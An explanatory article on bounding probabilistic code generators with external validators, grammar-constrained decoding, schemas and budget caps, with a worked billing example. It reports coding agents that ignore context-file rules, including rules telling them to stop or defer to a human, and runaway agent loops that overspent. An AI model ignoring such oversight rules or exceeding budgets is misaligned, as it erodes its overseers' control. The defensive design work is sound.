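# External validators, schemas and budget limits as controls on probabilistic code generators

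## How a code generator and the checks around it fit together

A large language model is a program that continues text, and because source code is text, it can write software on request. People use these models as code generators, often inside an agent, which runs the generator in a loop with tools so that it can read files, run commands and act on the results. At every step of the writing, the model computes a probability distribution over what comes next and software draws from it at random, so the same request can produce a correct program one time and a broken or harmful one the next.

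Engineers respond by surrounding the generator with ordinary software. A schema specifies, in machine-readable form, the fields and types an output must have. A budget caps tokens, money, time, tool calls or attempts. A stopping condition determines when a loop of generating and repairing ends. A write restriction limits which files, data and systems the generated code or the agent can change. A validator, such as a compiler or a test suite, accepts or rejects the finished program.

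Older programming tools needed fewer of these checks. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from the software security firm Trail of Bits, explains that a compiler preserves a program's meaning when translating it into another language, and that any change in meaning is a bug in the compiler. A language model doesn't guarantee this, even for a plain translation job.

Consider a small task. A company's billing program stores prices as whole numbers of cents. A developer asks an agent to add one function, `discounted_price(price_cents, percent)`, to the file `billing/pricing.py`. The agent must return its answer as JSON, a text format built from named fields, with exactly two fields: `path` for the file to change and `code` for the new function. A good reply might look like this:

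```json
{"path": "billing/pricing.py",
 "code": "def discounted_price(price_cents, percent):\n    return price_cents * (100 - percent) // 100"}
```

For 1,000 cents and 10 percent, the function returns 900. The double slash divides and rounds down. However, the developer didn't specify how to round. Taking 15 percent off 995 cents gives 845.75 cents, so this function returns 845, but an equally sensible one would return 846. The developer also didn't say what a discount of 120 percent should do.

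### Sampling and temperature

The model does not produce that function in one piece. It works in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and all the tokens so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a sampler draws one token, the token joins the text, and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole program is thus a product of many small choices:

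$$P(\text{program} \mid \text{prompt}) = p(t_1 \mid \text{prompt}) \cdot p(t_2 \mid \text{prompt}, t_1) \cdot p(t_3 \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, t_2) \cdots$$

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens each distribution. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a code generator has written `return price_cents * (100 - percent)`. In this invented example, the next token at temperature 1 is `//` with probability 0.60, `/` with 0.30 and `+` with 0.10. These probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. A single slash keeps the fraction, so if the generator picks it, the billing program will start handling fractions of a cent.

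As the temperature falls towards zero, all the probability gathers on the highest-scoring token, and "temperature 0" means by convention that the software always takes that token. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, call the output at this setting deterministic, which is true in theory but usually not on a real server. In an experiment reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines sent a large open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

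The cause is rounding. Computers store such numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the last digits. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the last digits determine which one is chosen. Thinking Machines shows that a model's computation repeats exactly if the server processes exactly the same batch of requests. But the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, and a different batch size leads to a different order of addition. This mostly rules out the common explanation, given in *Grounded Inference* (O'Neill, 2026), that results vary because parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. With routines that fix the order of addition whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but one test load took 42 seconds instead of 26, after some tuning.

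How much code varies between runs of the same prompt, and whether the variation matters, depends heavily on the model. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, had a range of models write a priority queue repeatedly at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the same file every time. Claude Opus 4.6 produced six variants in ten runs of the Rust version, but the variation was cosmetic, and all six passed all 28 tests. Mistral Medium produced 50 different Rust programs in 50 runs, and only 31 of them compiled. Higher temperatures add much more variety. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that gpt-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, gave distinct answers in roughly 24 percent of repeated runs at temperature 0 and in nearly all of them at 0.7.

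Users are losing the ability to set the temperature. Anthropic has rejected any non-default temperature since Claude Opus 4.7. According to its documentation, temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature at all.

Repeatable output is not necessarily correct. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a one-line C function, which adds 1 to an integer, into Python. All three gave the same answer, which changed the function's meaning. C leaves the result undefined when the integer grows too large for its storage, whereas Python returns a larger integer. Checking that runs or models agree would not have exposed this difference.

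### An instruction in the prompt and an external check

To tell a generator what to do, developers write standing instructions into a context file, often named AGENTS.md, which the agent software loads at the start of each session. These instructions enter the formula above only as part of the prompt, to the right of the bar, so they shift the probabilities. The formula supports O'Neill's statement that a prompt "is not a command". Because $e^{z_i/T}$ is positive for every finite score, no wording can reduce the probability of a forbidden token to exactly zero.

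An external check is a control that ordinary software runs outside the generator. Its verdict depends on the submitted code, and no argument the generator produces can change that verdict. The verdict still applies if the generator's later output ignores it.

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents follow an instruction when nothing else enforces it. The study added one line to the context files of 86 programming tasks, requiring the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. A session counted as compliant only if every such function carried the comment. When the rule was phrased as a plain order, Claude Opus 5 complied in 78.0 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 71.6 percent. When it was phrased as a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without…"),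 the rates were 70.7 and 17.3 percent, respectively. Two open-weight models in a different agent program never exceeded 21 percent with any wording. The study tested only one sentence per style, so the gaps may come from those particular sentences rather than from prohibitions in general. Either way, compliance varied with the wording, so an instruction alone does not guarantee that an agent will follow the rule.

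The same rule is easy to check externally. Tsuchida and colleagues needed mechanical scoring to get their figures, and a team could run the same kind of script on every proposed change and reject those without the comment. The script would not raise the share of changes that include the comment above 78 percent, but it would keep the other 22 percent out of the program.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, turned instructions from context files into measurement scripts and ran them on 6,541 commits (recorded changes to a code base) that agents had made in 268 repositories. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions fell into two groups, those that agents followed consistently and those that they essentially never followed. A decent average can therefore hide a rule that has no effect. Agents seem to comply least with rules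 that call for restraint. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested four agents on open-source projects' policies about AI contributions and found no compliance with rules that required the agent to refuse the work or hand it to a human. The samples were small (zero out of 30 is still compatible with a true rate of 11.6 percent), and part of the explanation is that the agents rarely opened the relevant policy file, doing so 12 times in 347 unaided runs.

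Some products offer both kinds of control side by side. Anthropic lets a developer give Claude a "task budget", which the model receives as a running countdown and which the documentation describes as a suggestion. The separate setting `max_tokens` is a hard ceiling on each request, and the model receives no information about it. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, developers can also attach "hooks", shell commands that the software runs at fixed points, so that, as Anthropic puts it, certain actions always happen "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them". (A hook can also consult a Claude model for a judgement, and then it is no longer an external check in the sense used here.)

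### The loop from proposal to commit

With the controls in place, the billing task runs as follows.

1. The agent reads `billing/pricing.py` and the generator writes a reply. The budget starts counting. A schema can already act here through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required form.
2. Software checks the form of the reply: whether it parses as JSON, and whether it contains `path` and `code` and nothing else.
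3. A validator examines the code. It might compile the file, then call `discounted_price` on a few prices and compare the results with known answers.
4. If a check fails, the stopping condition decides between another attempt, with the error message added to the prompt, and an end to the loop. An exhausted budget forces the end in either case.
5. If every check passes, the change takes effect at the commit boundary. The write restriction allows a change to `billing/pricing.py` and refuses one to any other file. It has to hold during the earlier steps as well, because an agent with tools can alter files long before it submits an answer.

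Published designs implement this outline differently. The validator in *PYTHALAB-MERA* (Iscan, 2026) checks syntax, undefined names, the required interface and imports, then does a trial run and finally tests behaviour. These checks are ordered from least to most resource-intensive, and the validator stops at the first failure. On three hard programming tasks, each run three times with at most three attempts per run, the system produced an accepted candidate in 8 of 9 runs, against 0 of 9 for a baseline in which the model refined its own work. Acceptance means that the candidate passed these checks, and Iscan states that it does not establish correctness.

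Iscan's system also writes each candidate into the target file before validating it. He points out that safe acceptance and safe writing are therefore separate claims. In the billing task, a broken `pricing.py` would be on the disk while the checks ran, and would stay there after the last failed attempt unless other software restored the old file.

O'Neill places the commit later. His design first tests each candidate in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and allows a fixed number of retries, such as three. Only a candidate that passes goes to the code repository, as a proposal for review. If the retries run out, the software logs the errors, halts the agent and calls for a human. The stage after the syntax test fits this design less well, because the software sends the processed data and the documentation back to the same model for a pass-or-fail verdict. Ordinary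 software then acts on a verdict that was sampled from a probability distribution. Iscan's optional model judge is safer because it can only veto programs that have already passed the validator.

### Sound, complete, and the two kinds of error

To say how good a check is, one must first name the property it checks for. Let $R$ be the set of programs that have the property and $A$ the set that the check accepts. The check is sound if it accepts nothing that breaks the property ($A \subseteq R$), and complete if it rejects nothing that satisfies it ($R \subseteq A$). When the property is correctness, a wrong program that passes is a false accept and a right program that fails is a false reject. (Many papers say "false positive" and "false negative".)

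| | Validator accepts | Validator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Program is right | correct accept | false reject (never, if the validator is complete) |
| Program is wrong | false accept (never, if the validator is sound) | correct reject |

A validator is trivially sound if it rejects everything and trivially complete if it accepts everything. A veto like Iscan's can only shrink the accepted set $A$, so it may remove false accepts and add false rejects, but not the reverse.

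Whether a validator is sound or complete depends on the property it checks. Python's own parser is both sound and complete for the property "this file is syntactically valid in this version of Python". For the property "this function computes the right price", the parser is still complete, since every right function parses, but it is unsound because it also accepts many wrong ones. Suppose the generator writes `return price_cents - percent`, which subtracts the percentage as if it were an amount in cents. A validator whose only test is "10 percent off 100 cents is 90 cents" would falsely accept this function, because 100 minus 10 is also 90. If the developer had specified rounding down, a test that required 846 cents for the 995-cent item would be wrong, and it would falsely reject the correct function from the start of this section. Until the developer specifies how to round, neither label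 applies to the result of the 995-cent test, because the right answer is undecided.

Trail of Bits describes a case in which Vendetect, the firm's plagiarism detector, crashed when a developer ran it. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function it judged risky, and rewrote the function. The crash disappeared, so a check that looked only for crashes would have passed the repair. But the tool's output was now empty and its unit tests failed. The original function turned out to have been sound, and the real cause was two file names that differed only in capitalisation.

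A check can come close to being both sound and complete when software can fully inspect the property being checked. Software can tell whether a reply has the two required fields, whether a counter has reached its limit, and whether a path is on the permitted list. These controls limit an output's format, the resources used to produce it, and the files it touches. Correctness is harder to check because it covers every price and percentage the billing program will ever handle, and the developer wrote down only part of what the program should do. The function that subtracts percent from cents can arrive as valid JSON on the first attempt, far below budget and in the one permitted file, and still charge 990 cents instead of 900 for a 1,000-cent item at 10 percent off.

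## Schemas and grammars that restrict form during generation

The developer in the billing task asked for a JSON reply with exactly two fields, `path` and `code`. Software can check the finished reply and discard it if it fails. Constrained decoding acts earlier, after the model computes its scores and before the sampler draws a token. It sets the score of every token that would break the required form to minus infinity, which makes the token's probability exactly zero, something no prompt can achieve.

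### One token at a time

The software needs the required form written as a grammar, a set of rules that generates exactly the permitted texts. Most tools use context-free grammars, whose rules can nest. For example, a JSON object contains values, which may themselves be objects, to any depth. A parser tracks this nesting with a stack, which lists the open structures and what each still requires. Suppose the generator has written `{"path": "billing/pricing.py"`. The stack now holds an open object that still lacks `code`, and the next token is chosen as follows.

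1. The parser reads the latest token and updates its stack.
2. The software works out which tokens keep the text completable, meaning that at least one continuation still leads to a permitted text. A comma qualifies, and so does a line break, because JSON ignores white space between its elements. A closing brace does not, since the object would end without `code`.
3. A mask sets the probability of every other token to zero.
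4. The software divides the surviving probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. If the model gave the comma 0.70, the brace 0.20 and the line break 0.10, the comma now has 0.875 and the line break 0.125.
5. The sampler draws a token from the new distribution. The mask admits the special token that ends the output only when the text is already complete.

The condition in the second step often goes by the name of prefix feasibility. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define it formally. If $x$ is the text so far, $V$ the vocabulary and $L$ the set of permitted texts, the allowed tokens are

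$$C(x) = \{\, v \in V \mid \text{there is a text } y \text{ such that } xvy \in L \,\}$$

and the masked distribution for a token $v$ in $C(x)$ is

$$q(v \mid x) = \frac{p(v \mid x)}{\sum_{u \in C(x)} p(u \mid x)}.$$

The sum in the denominator is the share of the model's probability that survives the mask, 0.80 in the example.

A naive implementation runs the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step, which takes about 128,000 trials for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3, both families of open models. Li and colleagues precompute which parser stacks accept each token and merge these conditions into one classifier of stacks. During generation, the software inspects the stack once and looks up a finished mask. They report computing masks up to 700 times faster than earlier tools for the grammars of full programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON with a schema, with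 overall speed close to unconstrained generation. Preparing a complex grammar takes a long time, so the method is mainly useful for grammars that many people use or that one team uses often.

### Where tokens and grammar symbols part ways

Grammar rules refer to symbols such as numbers, names and brackets, and a component called a lexer groups characters into these symbols. The model's tokens are common character sequences that need not match these symbols. One token can hold a whole symbol, a fragment of one, or the end of one and the beginning of the next. For example, the token `",` closes a string and adds the comma after it.

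It is also often unclear which symbol the last characters belong to. A single `/` in the billing function might be division or the first half of `//`. The 2 in `1+2` may be complete, or the next token may turn it into 21. The software therefore has to track every way the unfinished symbol could end. Some tools approximate this to save time. SynCode, an open-source decoder, looks only at the first two grammar symbols that a token could produce, which lets some invalid tokens through, according to Li and colleagues.

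### From fields to types to behaviour

A schema for two text fields is one of the simplest constraints, and tools enforce it by translating it into a small grammar. Developers can go further and constrain the code itself, but each kind of constraint leaves some aspects of the output unrestricted.

| Constraint | What it blocks in the billing task | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| JSON schema | a reply without `code` | any text at all inside `code` |
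| Python grammar | an unclosed bracket in the function | `return price * percent`, although nothing defines `price` |
| Name and type rules | the undefined name, or text returned where the signature requires a whole number | `return price_cents - percent` |
| Rules about behaviour | violations of one stated property, such as a possible division by zero | every mistake outside that property |

A grammar alone can prevent few of the compile errors in generated TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. Only about 6 percent are syntax errors, while about 94 percent violate the type system, according to earlier figures cited in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026). A context-free grammar cannot express the type rules, because whether a name may appear at some point depends on declarations elsewhere in the program. In 2025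 Niels Mündler and colleagues published a decoder that instead runs a type checker on every partial program. Such a checker has to handle unfinished code. It might reject `1 + myString` as a finished expression, but an unfinished one can still become `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers.

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a general framework. The user supplies a grammar and "semantic pruners", functions that remove forbidden programs from a set. For each partial text, the software represents the set of all programs that the text could still become. This set is usually infinite, but its structure repeats, so it can be stored in memory as a graph with loops. The software then applies the pruners and tests whether any programs remain.

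In the introductory example, the output must be a sum of odd integers whose total is even. After `1+2`, the decoder blocks a plus sign because the sum would then contain the even number 2. It still allows another 2 because the text can become `1+221`, a sum of two odd numbers with an even total.

To test the framework, Nagy and colleagues had three small code models rewrite ten short programs into equivalent ones, at five temperatures each. The equivalence constraint allowed only programs that a list of algebraic rules could turn into the original. When the prompt asked the models to mark off their code from any commentary, they produced an equivalent program in 26 of 150 runs without constraints, 39 with a grammar and 124 with the equivalence constraint. The equivalence check typically added between 50 and 230 milliseconds per token. On the same hardware, the largest model needed 81 milliseconds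 to produce a token.

For harder properties, pruners have to approximate the check, because no procedure can decide in general whether an infinite set of programs contains one with a given property. ChopChop's type pruner, for example, discards what it can show to be ill-typed and keeps the rest.

*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) extends these restrictions to safety rules for C, such as never writing through a pointer that may be null. The software translates the partial program and the rules into logical formulas, and an automated solver searches for a safe completion. In one run, the model wrote `assert(arr)` at the top of a function and later began to read from the array with `arr[`, a bracket the decoder would have blocked without the assertion.

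However, between 21.7 and 25.4 percent of the solver's queries hit the five-second limit, depending on the temperature. A conservative setting then rejects the token, which may rule out a valid program. The speculative setting, which Maghera and colleagues used in their experiments, accepts the token unchecked. A later query covers the whole text and can expose the mistake, but their implementation could not go back and repair it. They conclude that checking at the end of each statement is more practical than checking at each token. They also did not model memory fully, so a program that passes every query can still misuse memory in ways the queries do not check.

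### What the guarantee covers, and how a token limit breaks it

If the mask admits only tokens that keep the text completable, every finished output belongs to $L$, but the mask does not guarantee that an output will finish.

In the version Nagy and colleagues prove, the decoder checks the finished text against the constraint again and returns it only if it passes, so the output is sound even when the mask lets bad tokens through. If the mask is complete, meaning it never blocks text that could still be completed into a valid program, constrained decoding can return every valid program that unconstrained decoding can, with at least the same probability. This holds for the two common sampling methods that draw only from the most probable tokens at each step.

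Now suppose that the billing reply runs into a token limit, a setting that mostly serves to control spending, and stops here:

```
{"path": "billing/pricing.py", "code": "def discounted_price(price_cents, percent):\n    return price_cents
```

Every token was allowed and the text was completable at every step, but it is not valid JSON.

In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) measured how often three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters produced output that parsed as JSON within a limit of 120 tokens. They used 100 tasks, each with its own schema. Llama-3.1-8B's output parsed in 63.7 percent of unconstrained runs and in 88 to 96 percent of runs with four established masking tools. Masking made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-7B, whose output parsed in 93.6 percent of unconstrained runs and in 92 to 95 percent of runs with the same tools.

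To keep the token limit from cutting off an incomplete text, a lookahead decoder computes before generation, for each parser state, a number of tokens that is enough to complete the text. During generation, it blocks any token after which this number would exceed the tokens left. For example, suppose a text must consist of balanced parentheses followed by an `x`, and the limit is three tokens. An ordinary mask allows `(((`, which uses up the limit and is invalid. The lookahead decoder allows the first parenthesis, because `)x` completes the text and two tokens are left. It blocks a second one, because `))x` needs three tokens and only one would be left. The only possible outputs are `x` and `()x`.

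Let $T$ be the token limit and $d(e_0)$ the computed distance from the starting state to a complete text. The theorem states that every output the decoder returns belongs to the grammar, and that the decoder returns at least one output if $d(e_0) \le T$. The second guarantee holds because, at each step, the decoder has at least one partial text with a known completion that fits into the remaining tokens. It always adds the first token of that completion to the candidates, however low the model ranks it, and choosing this token brings the end one step closer. If $d(e_0) > T$, the decoder reports that it cannot certify a completion. A short enough completion may still exist, because the computed distance is an upper bound and covers nesting only up to a fixed depth.

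At 120 tokens, every output from the new decoder parsed and matched its schema on all three models. Each output took about 3.5 to 4 seconds, compared with 1 to 1.6 seconds for XGrammar, the fastest masking tool. Preparation took 0.29 seconds for an average JSON schema, but 3 hours and 40 minutes for SQL.

Lookahead explains only part of this success. When Collura and colleagues raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, nearly all outputs of the older tools parsed, but only 79 to 93 percent matched the schema. They attribute the failures to decoders without lookahead, which keep opening new structures and get no signal to close them. This can explain unfinished texts, but it hardly explains why finished ones would break the schema. With SynCode and Llama-3.1-8B, all 100 documents were valid JSON, yet 17 of them broke the schema. A decoder that enforced the schema exactly could not have completed those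 17, so SynCode's grammar was probably looser than the schema. Part of Collura and colleagues' advantage likely comes from building a separate grammar for each schema.

Lookahead can also hide a failure. As the limit approaches, it allows only tokens that close open structures. In the billing reply above, it would force a quotation mark and a brace after `return price_cents`. The reply would then be valid JSON with both fields, containing a valid Python function that ignores the discount and charges the full price. With an ordinary mask, the reply would have been cut off, and the broken JSON would have failed the next check. A reply that has used nearly all its tokens may therefore be incomplete even when its form is valid.

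### How a mask shifts the probabilities

A mask changes more than the forbidden tokens. Suppose a model starts its output with token A with probability 0.9 and with token B with probability 0.1. After A, the valid continuations have a total probability of 0.01, and after B they have 0.9. The model on its own would then produce

- a valid output starting with A with probability $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$,
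- a valid output starting with B with probability $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$.

Among the model's valid outputs, about 9 percent ($0.009 / 0.099$) start with A. The mask allows both tokens because both can lead to a valid text, so the constrained decoder picks A 90 percent of the time. It then forces a continuation that the model gave a probability of 1 percent. Every output is valid, but the decoder begins with A about ten times as often as it should.

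The error arises because the mask tests whether a valid completion exists and ignores how probable it is. A decoder that preserved the model's own preferences among valid outputs would use

$$q^*(v \mid x) \propto p(v \mid x) \cdot P(\text{valid completion} \mid xv).$$

The last factor is a sum over all possible continuations, which has far too many terms to compute for real programs. Several sampling methods avoid computing the full sum.

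Rejection sampling generates whole outputs without a mask and throws away the invalid ones. It gives exactly the right distribution, but it needs about ten attempts per valid output in this example and many more when valid outputs are rare.

Sequential Monte Carlo, which the tool GenLM uses, keeps the mask and corrects for it with weights. It develops many partial texts in parallel and, at each step, multiplies each text's weight by the share of probability that survives the mask. Of 1,000 partial texts, about 900 start with A and have a final weight of 0.01 each, or 9 in total. The other 100 start with B and have a weight of 0.9 each, or 90 in total. Drawing in proportion to weight gives A a share of 9 out of 99, which is the correct 9 percent. But the correction needs enough partial texts. With only five, there is a 59 percent chance that none starts with B, in which case weighting cannot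 give B any share.

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one valid output, proposes another and switches to it with a probability that depends on how likely each output is under the model and how often the masked decoder produces it. In the example, the chain accepts every proposed move from A to B, but only one in 90 proposed moves from B to A. In the long run it spends 9 percent of its time at A. Biagiola and colleagues mention a method of this kind by Gonzalez and colleagues, and another by Park and colleagues that approaches the right distribution in the limit.

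These corrections restore the model's relative probabilities among valid outputs, and they help only as far as those probabilities favor correct outputs. Collura and colleagues tried GenLM with four or five partial texts on Spider, a set of questions that a model must translate into SQL queries. The share of queries that returned the right result rose from 53.8 to 59.2 percent with Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 61.4 to 51.9 percent with Qwen2.5-7B.

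Results from their own decoder show how much forced tokens can reduce accuracy. The decoder searches for a highly probable valid output rather than trying to reproduce the model's distribution. When it followed only one partial query at a time, with no distance-based adjustment of the scores, every query from Llama-3.1-8B was valid SQL, but only 22.1 percent returned the right result, far fewer than without any constraint. Following four partial queries at once raised the figure to 60.4 percent. With a single partial query, the decoder more often has to fall back on a token that the grammar supplies but to which the model assigns a low probability.

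### Constraints that also block correct programs

The damage grows when the constraint is incomplete and the mask also removes tokens that lead to correct programs. TypeScript allows a function to call a helper defined further down the file, but the type-constrained decoder by Mündler and colleagues does not support such forward references. Biagiola and colleagues show the effect in a task that asks for the number of even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without a constraint, the model called a helper named `isPalindrome` and defined it below. With the constraint, the mask blocked that name, and the model completed `is` as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program passed the type checker but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the model repeated the same tokens until it hit the limit.

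Biagiola and colleagues compared this decoder with unconstrained generation on the six models that Mündler and colleagues used. The tasks were TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with tests. They ran each combination ten times at three temperatures, with a limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds per program. They used only the weakest and the strongest model on MBPP. The table gives the percentages for HumanEval at temperature 0.1.

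| Model | Passes all tests, unconstrained | Passes all tests, constrained | Compiles, unconstrained | Compiles, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7 | 32.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4 | 67.6 | 98.3 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.3 | 72.3 | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 | 68.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3 | 46.5 | 92.6 | 94.9 |

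Unconstrained generation passed the tests more often in every combination of model, benchmark and temperature, though the difference was not statistically significant in two combinations, both at temperature 1.0. Part of the gap comes from programs that never finished. In the runs behind the table, constrained generation exceeded its limits in 3.5 to 7.6 percent of cases and unconstrained generation in at most 0.1 percent. The constraint is also incomplete. Of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without it, the decoder's type checker would have rejected 982, or 23 percent.

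Earlier work had credited constrained decoding with improving functional correctness by reducing compile errors. The type-constrained decoder does reduce compile errors, at least with weaker models. Nagy and colleagues ran it on 72 TypeScript tasks with the same three small code models and five temperatures as before. Programs compiled in 1,035 of 1,080 runs with the decoder, against 781 without a constraint. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B at temperature 1.0, the number that compiled rose from 9 to 67 out of 72. But the experiment measured only whether programs compiled, and a program that wrongly uses `isNaN` in place of `isPalindrome` can still compile. Nagy and colleagues had also chosen tasks solvable in a small part of TypeScript, where an incomplete constraint does less harm.

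Their own grammar had the same problem. It covered only this small part of the language. When it was the only constraint, 651 of the 1,080 programs compiled, fewer than with no constraint.

One way to close the gap between constrained and unconstrained results is to train the model to stay within the constraint. Biagiola and colleagues did this by rewarding every program that passed the decoder's type checker. Training raised the constrained HumanEval score of Qwen2.5-32B from 72.3 to 77.6 percent, but the same trained model scored 82.0 percent without the constraint. For Gemma-2-2B the gap almost vanished, but mainly because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7 to 32.8 percent. The training tasks came from the same two benchmarks as the test tasks, so gains on new tasks could be smaller.

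The other way is to make the constraint complete. The study tested this by enforcing the full grammar of TOML, a simple format for configuration files, on 100 tasks, again with ten runs each. Gemma-2-2B's rate of exact matches with the reference file rose from 31.3 to 48.1 percent, a relative gain of 54 percent. Qwen2.5-32B's rose from 40.3 to 41.3 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent. Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B, the newest and largest model in the study, stayed at 62.5 percent. Apart from runs that timed out, it made syntax errors in only 0.2 percent of cases, so the grammar had almost nothing to fix.

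Then they removed single features from the grammar. Forbidding comments made no difference. Forbidding the optional space before an equals sign, so that `foo = 1` had to become `foo= 1`, cut the 80B model's exact matches from 62.5 to 1.9 percent. Nearly all its runs timed out. That space does not affect the meaning of a TOML file, and a team writing its own grammar could easily leave out such a detail and would then probably blame the model for the result.

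Biagiola and colleagues still recommend putting soundness before completeness, because the guarantee depends on soundness, but their results seem to favour the opposite order. The complete TOML grammar was unsound, since it allowed files that define the same key twice, yet it helped two models and harmed none. The incomplete type constraint lowered the test results of all six models. The proof by Nagy and colleagues shows that designers can also keep the guarantee by using a mask that blocks only texts that cannot become valid, and then checking the finished program. An ordinary compiler can do this check for types.

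### Valid outputs with the wrong content

Even a complete and perfectly enforced grammar does little to ensure that the content is correct. Collura and colleagues also had models translate instructions for drones into formulas of temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and when. With their decoder, 100 percent of the formulas were well-formed, but only 29.6 percent of those from Llama-3.1-8B and 31.6 percent of those from Qwen2.5-7B were equivalent to the correct formula.

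In the rewriting experiment by Nagy and colleagues, CodeLlama-7B produced English prose that the grammar accepted. The prompt specified that the output should be only a program, but the model began with the sentence "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program". In the small functional language used in the experiment, a function call is the function's name followed by its arguments, separated by spaces. The parser therefore read the sentence as a call to a function named `Here` with the arguments `is`, `an`, `equivalent` and so on. Each word was a permitted name, so the mask blocked none of them. JSON schemas have the same gap wherever they permit free text. For example, the `code` field in the billing reply could hold an apology instead of a function.

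The same model also produced real code that was wrong. Asked to rewrite `start + (end - start) * scale` under the grammar constraint, it multiplied `start` and `end` by `scale` and returned the difference, without adding `start`. For a start of 10, an end of 20 and a scale of 2, the original gives 30 and the new version gives 20. The equivalence constraint rules out both the English sentence and this program, because neither is equivalent to the original. The constraint is not quite complete. In a manual check of 600 outputs generated without it, Nagy and colleagues found 8 that could be called equivalent but that their rewriting rules could not prove equivalent. The constraint also needs a correct program to compare against. A developer who wants an existing function tidied up has one, but the developer who asked for `discounted_price` does not.

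## Budgets for tokens, money, time and attempts

Schemas and grammars restrict each output an agent produces. A budget limits how many outputs it can produce before one passes, and how many tokens and how much money and time it can use on them. Software keeps a running total, compares it with a cap, and refuses further work that would exceed the cap.

### What a budget counts

An agent uses tokens, money, time and tool calls at once, so *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) caps each one separately and stops the agent as soon as it reaches any cap.

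A cap on one resource does not reliably limit another. Agent software usually sends the whole conversation again with every call, so calls get more expensive as the work goes on. If each step adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation, ten calls process 275,000 input tokens and twenty calls process 1,050,000, nearly four times as many. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested the built-in step limits of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, on a retry loop with a cap of $0.0054. With one of Anthropic's models, the overshoot reached 1,395 percent of the cap. Khan included these limits because developers use them as spending caps, although they only count steps.

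A token budget also omits costs such as paid web searches and servers that the agent rents. Model providers offer their own caps, such as a spending limit for a whole account. Khan considers these stronger than anything a customer can build, because no code on the customer's side can bypass them. But a provider's cap cannot give each agent in a session its own share or apply across two providers.

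### Overruns on record

The best-known story about a missing budget concerns a $47,000 agent bill. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises an account by GetOnStack, which used four agents to research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and they repeated this for eleven days before anyone noticed.

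Anhaia writes in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* that the story of the $47,000 agent loop first appeared on Medium and then on the news site Tech Startups in November 2025. Ye and Tan open their paper with the story and cite Tech Startups. The details match, so all versions probably go back to GetOnStack, which was advertising a platform for running agents. The weekly costs that ZenML repeats ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) add up to only $25,658 of the $47,000. The loop is plausible, but the amount remains a company's unconfirmed claim.

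Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and catalogued 110 reports from 2023 to 2026. He counts 63 of them as confirmed incidents. Most of the other 47 are requests for a budget feature or admissions by maintainers that one is missing. In one incident, a loop in the Claude Code feature that condenses long conversations cost a user $235 in four days. The most expensive incident cost about $2,150, less than a twentieth of the GetOnStack figure.

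The catalogue is a convenience sample. Khan chose projects partly because they had a budget option or a report of a cost overrun, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are, as he acknowledges. He also looked at 20 popular projects without filtering for budget problems and found similar reports in 12 of them, though only one person classified those. He found no case in which anything stopped an overrun before a user had paid. This follows from his method, because users don't complain about overruns that software prevents.

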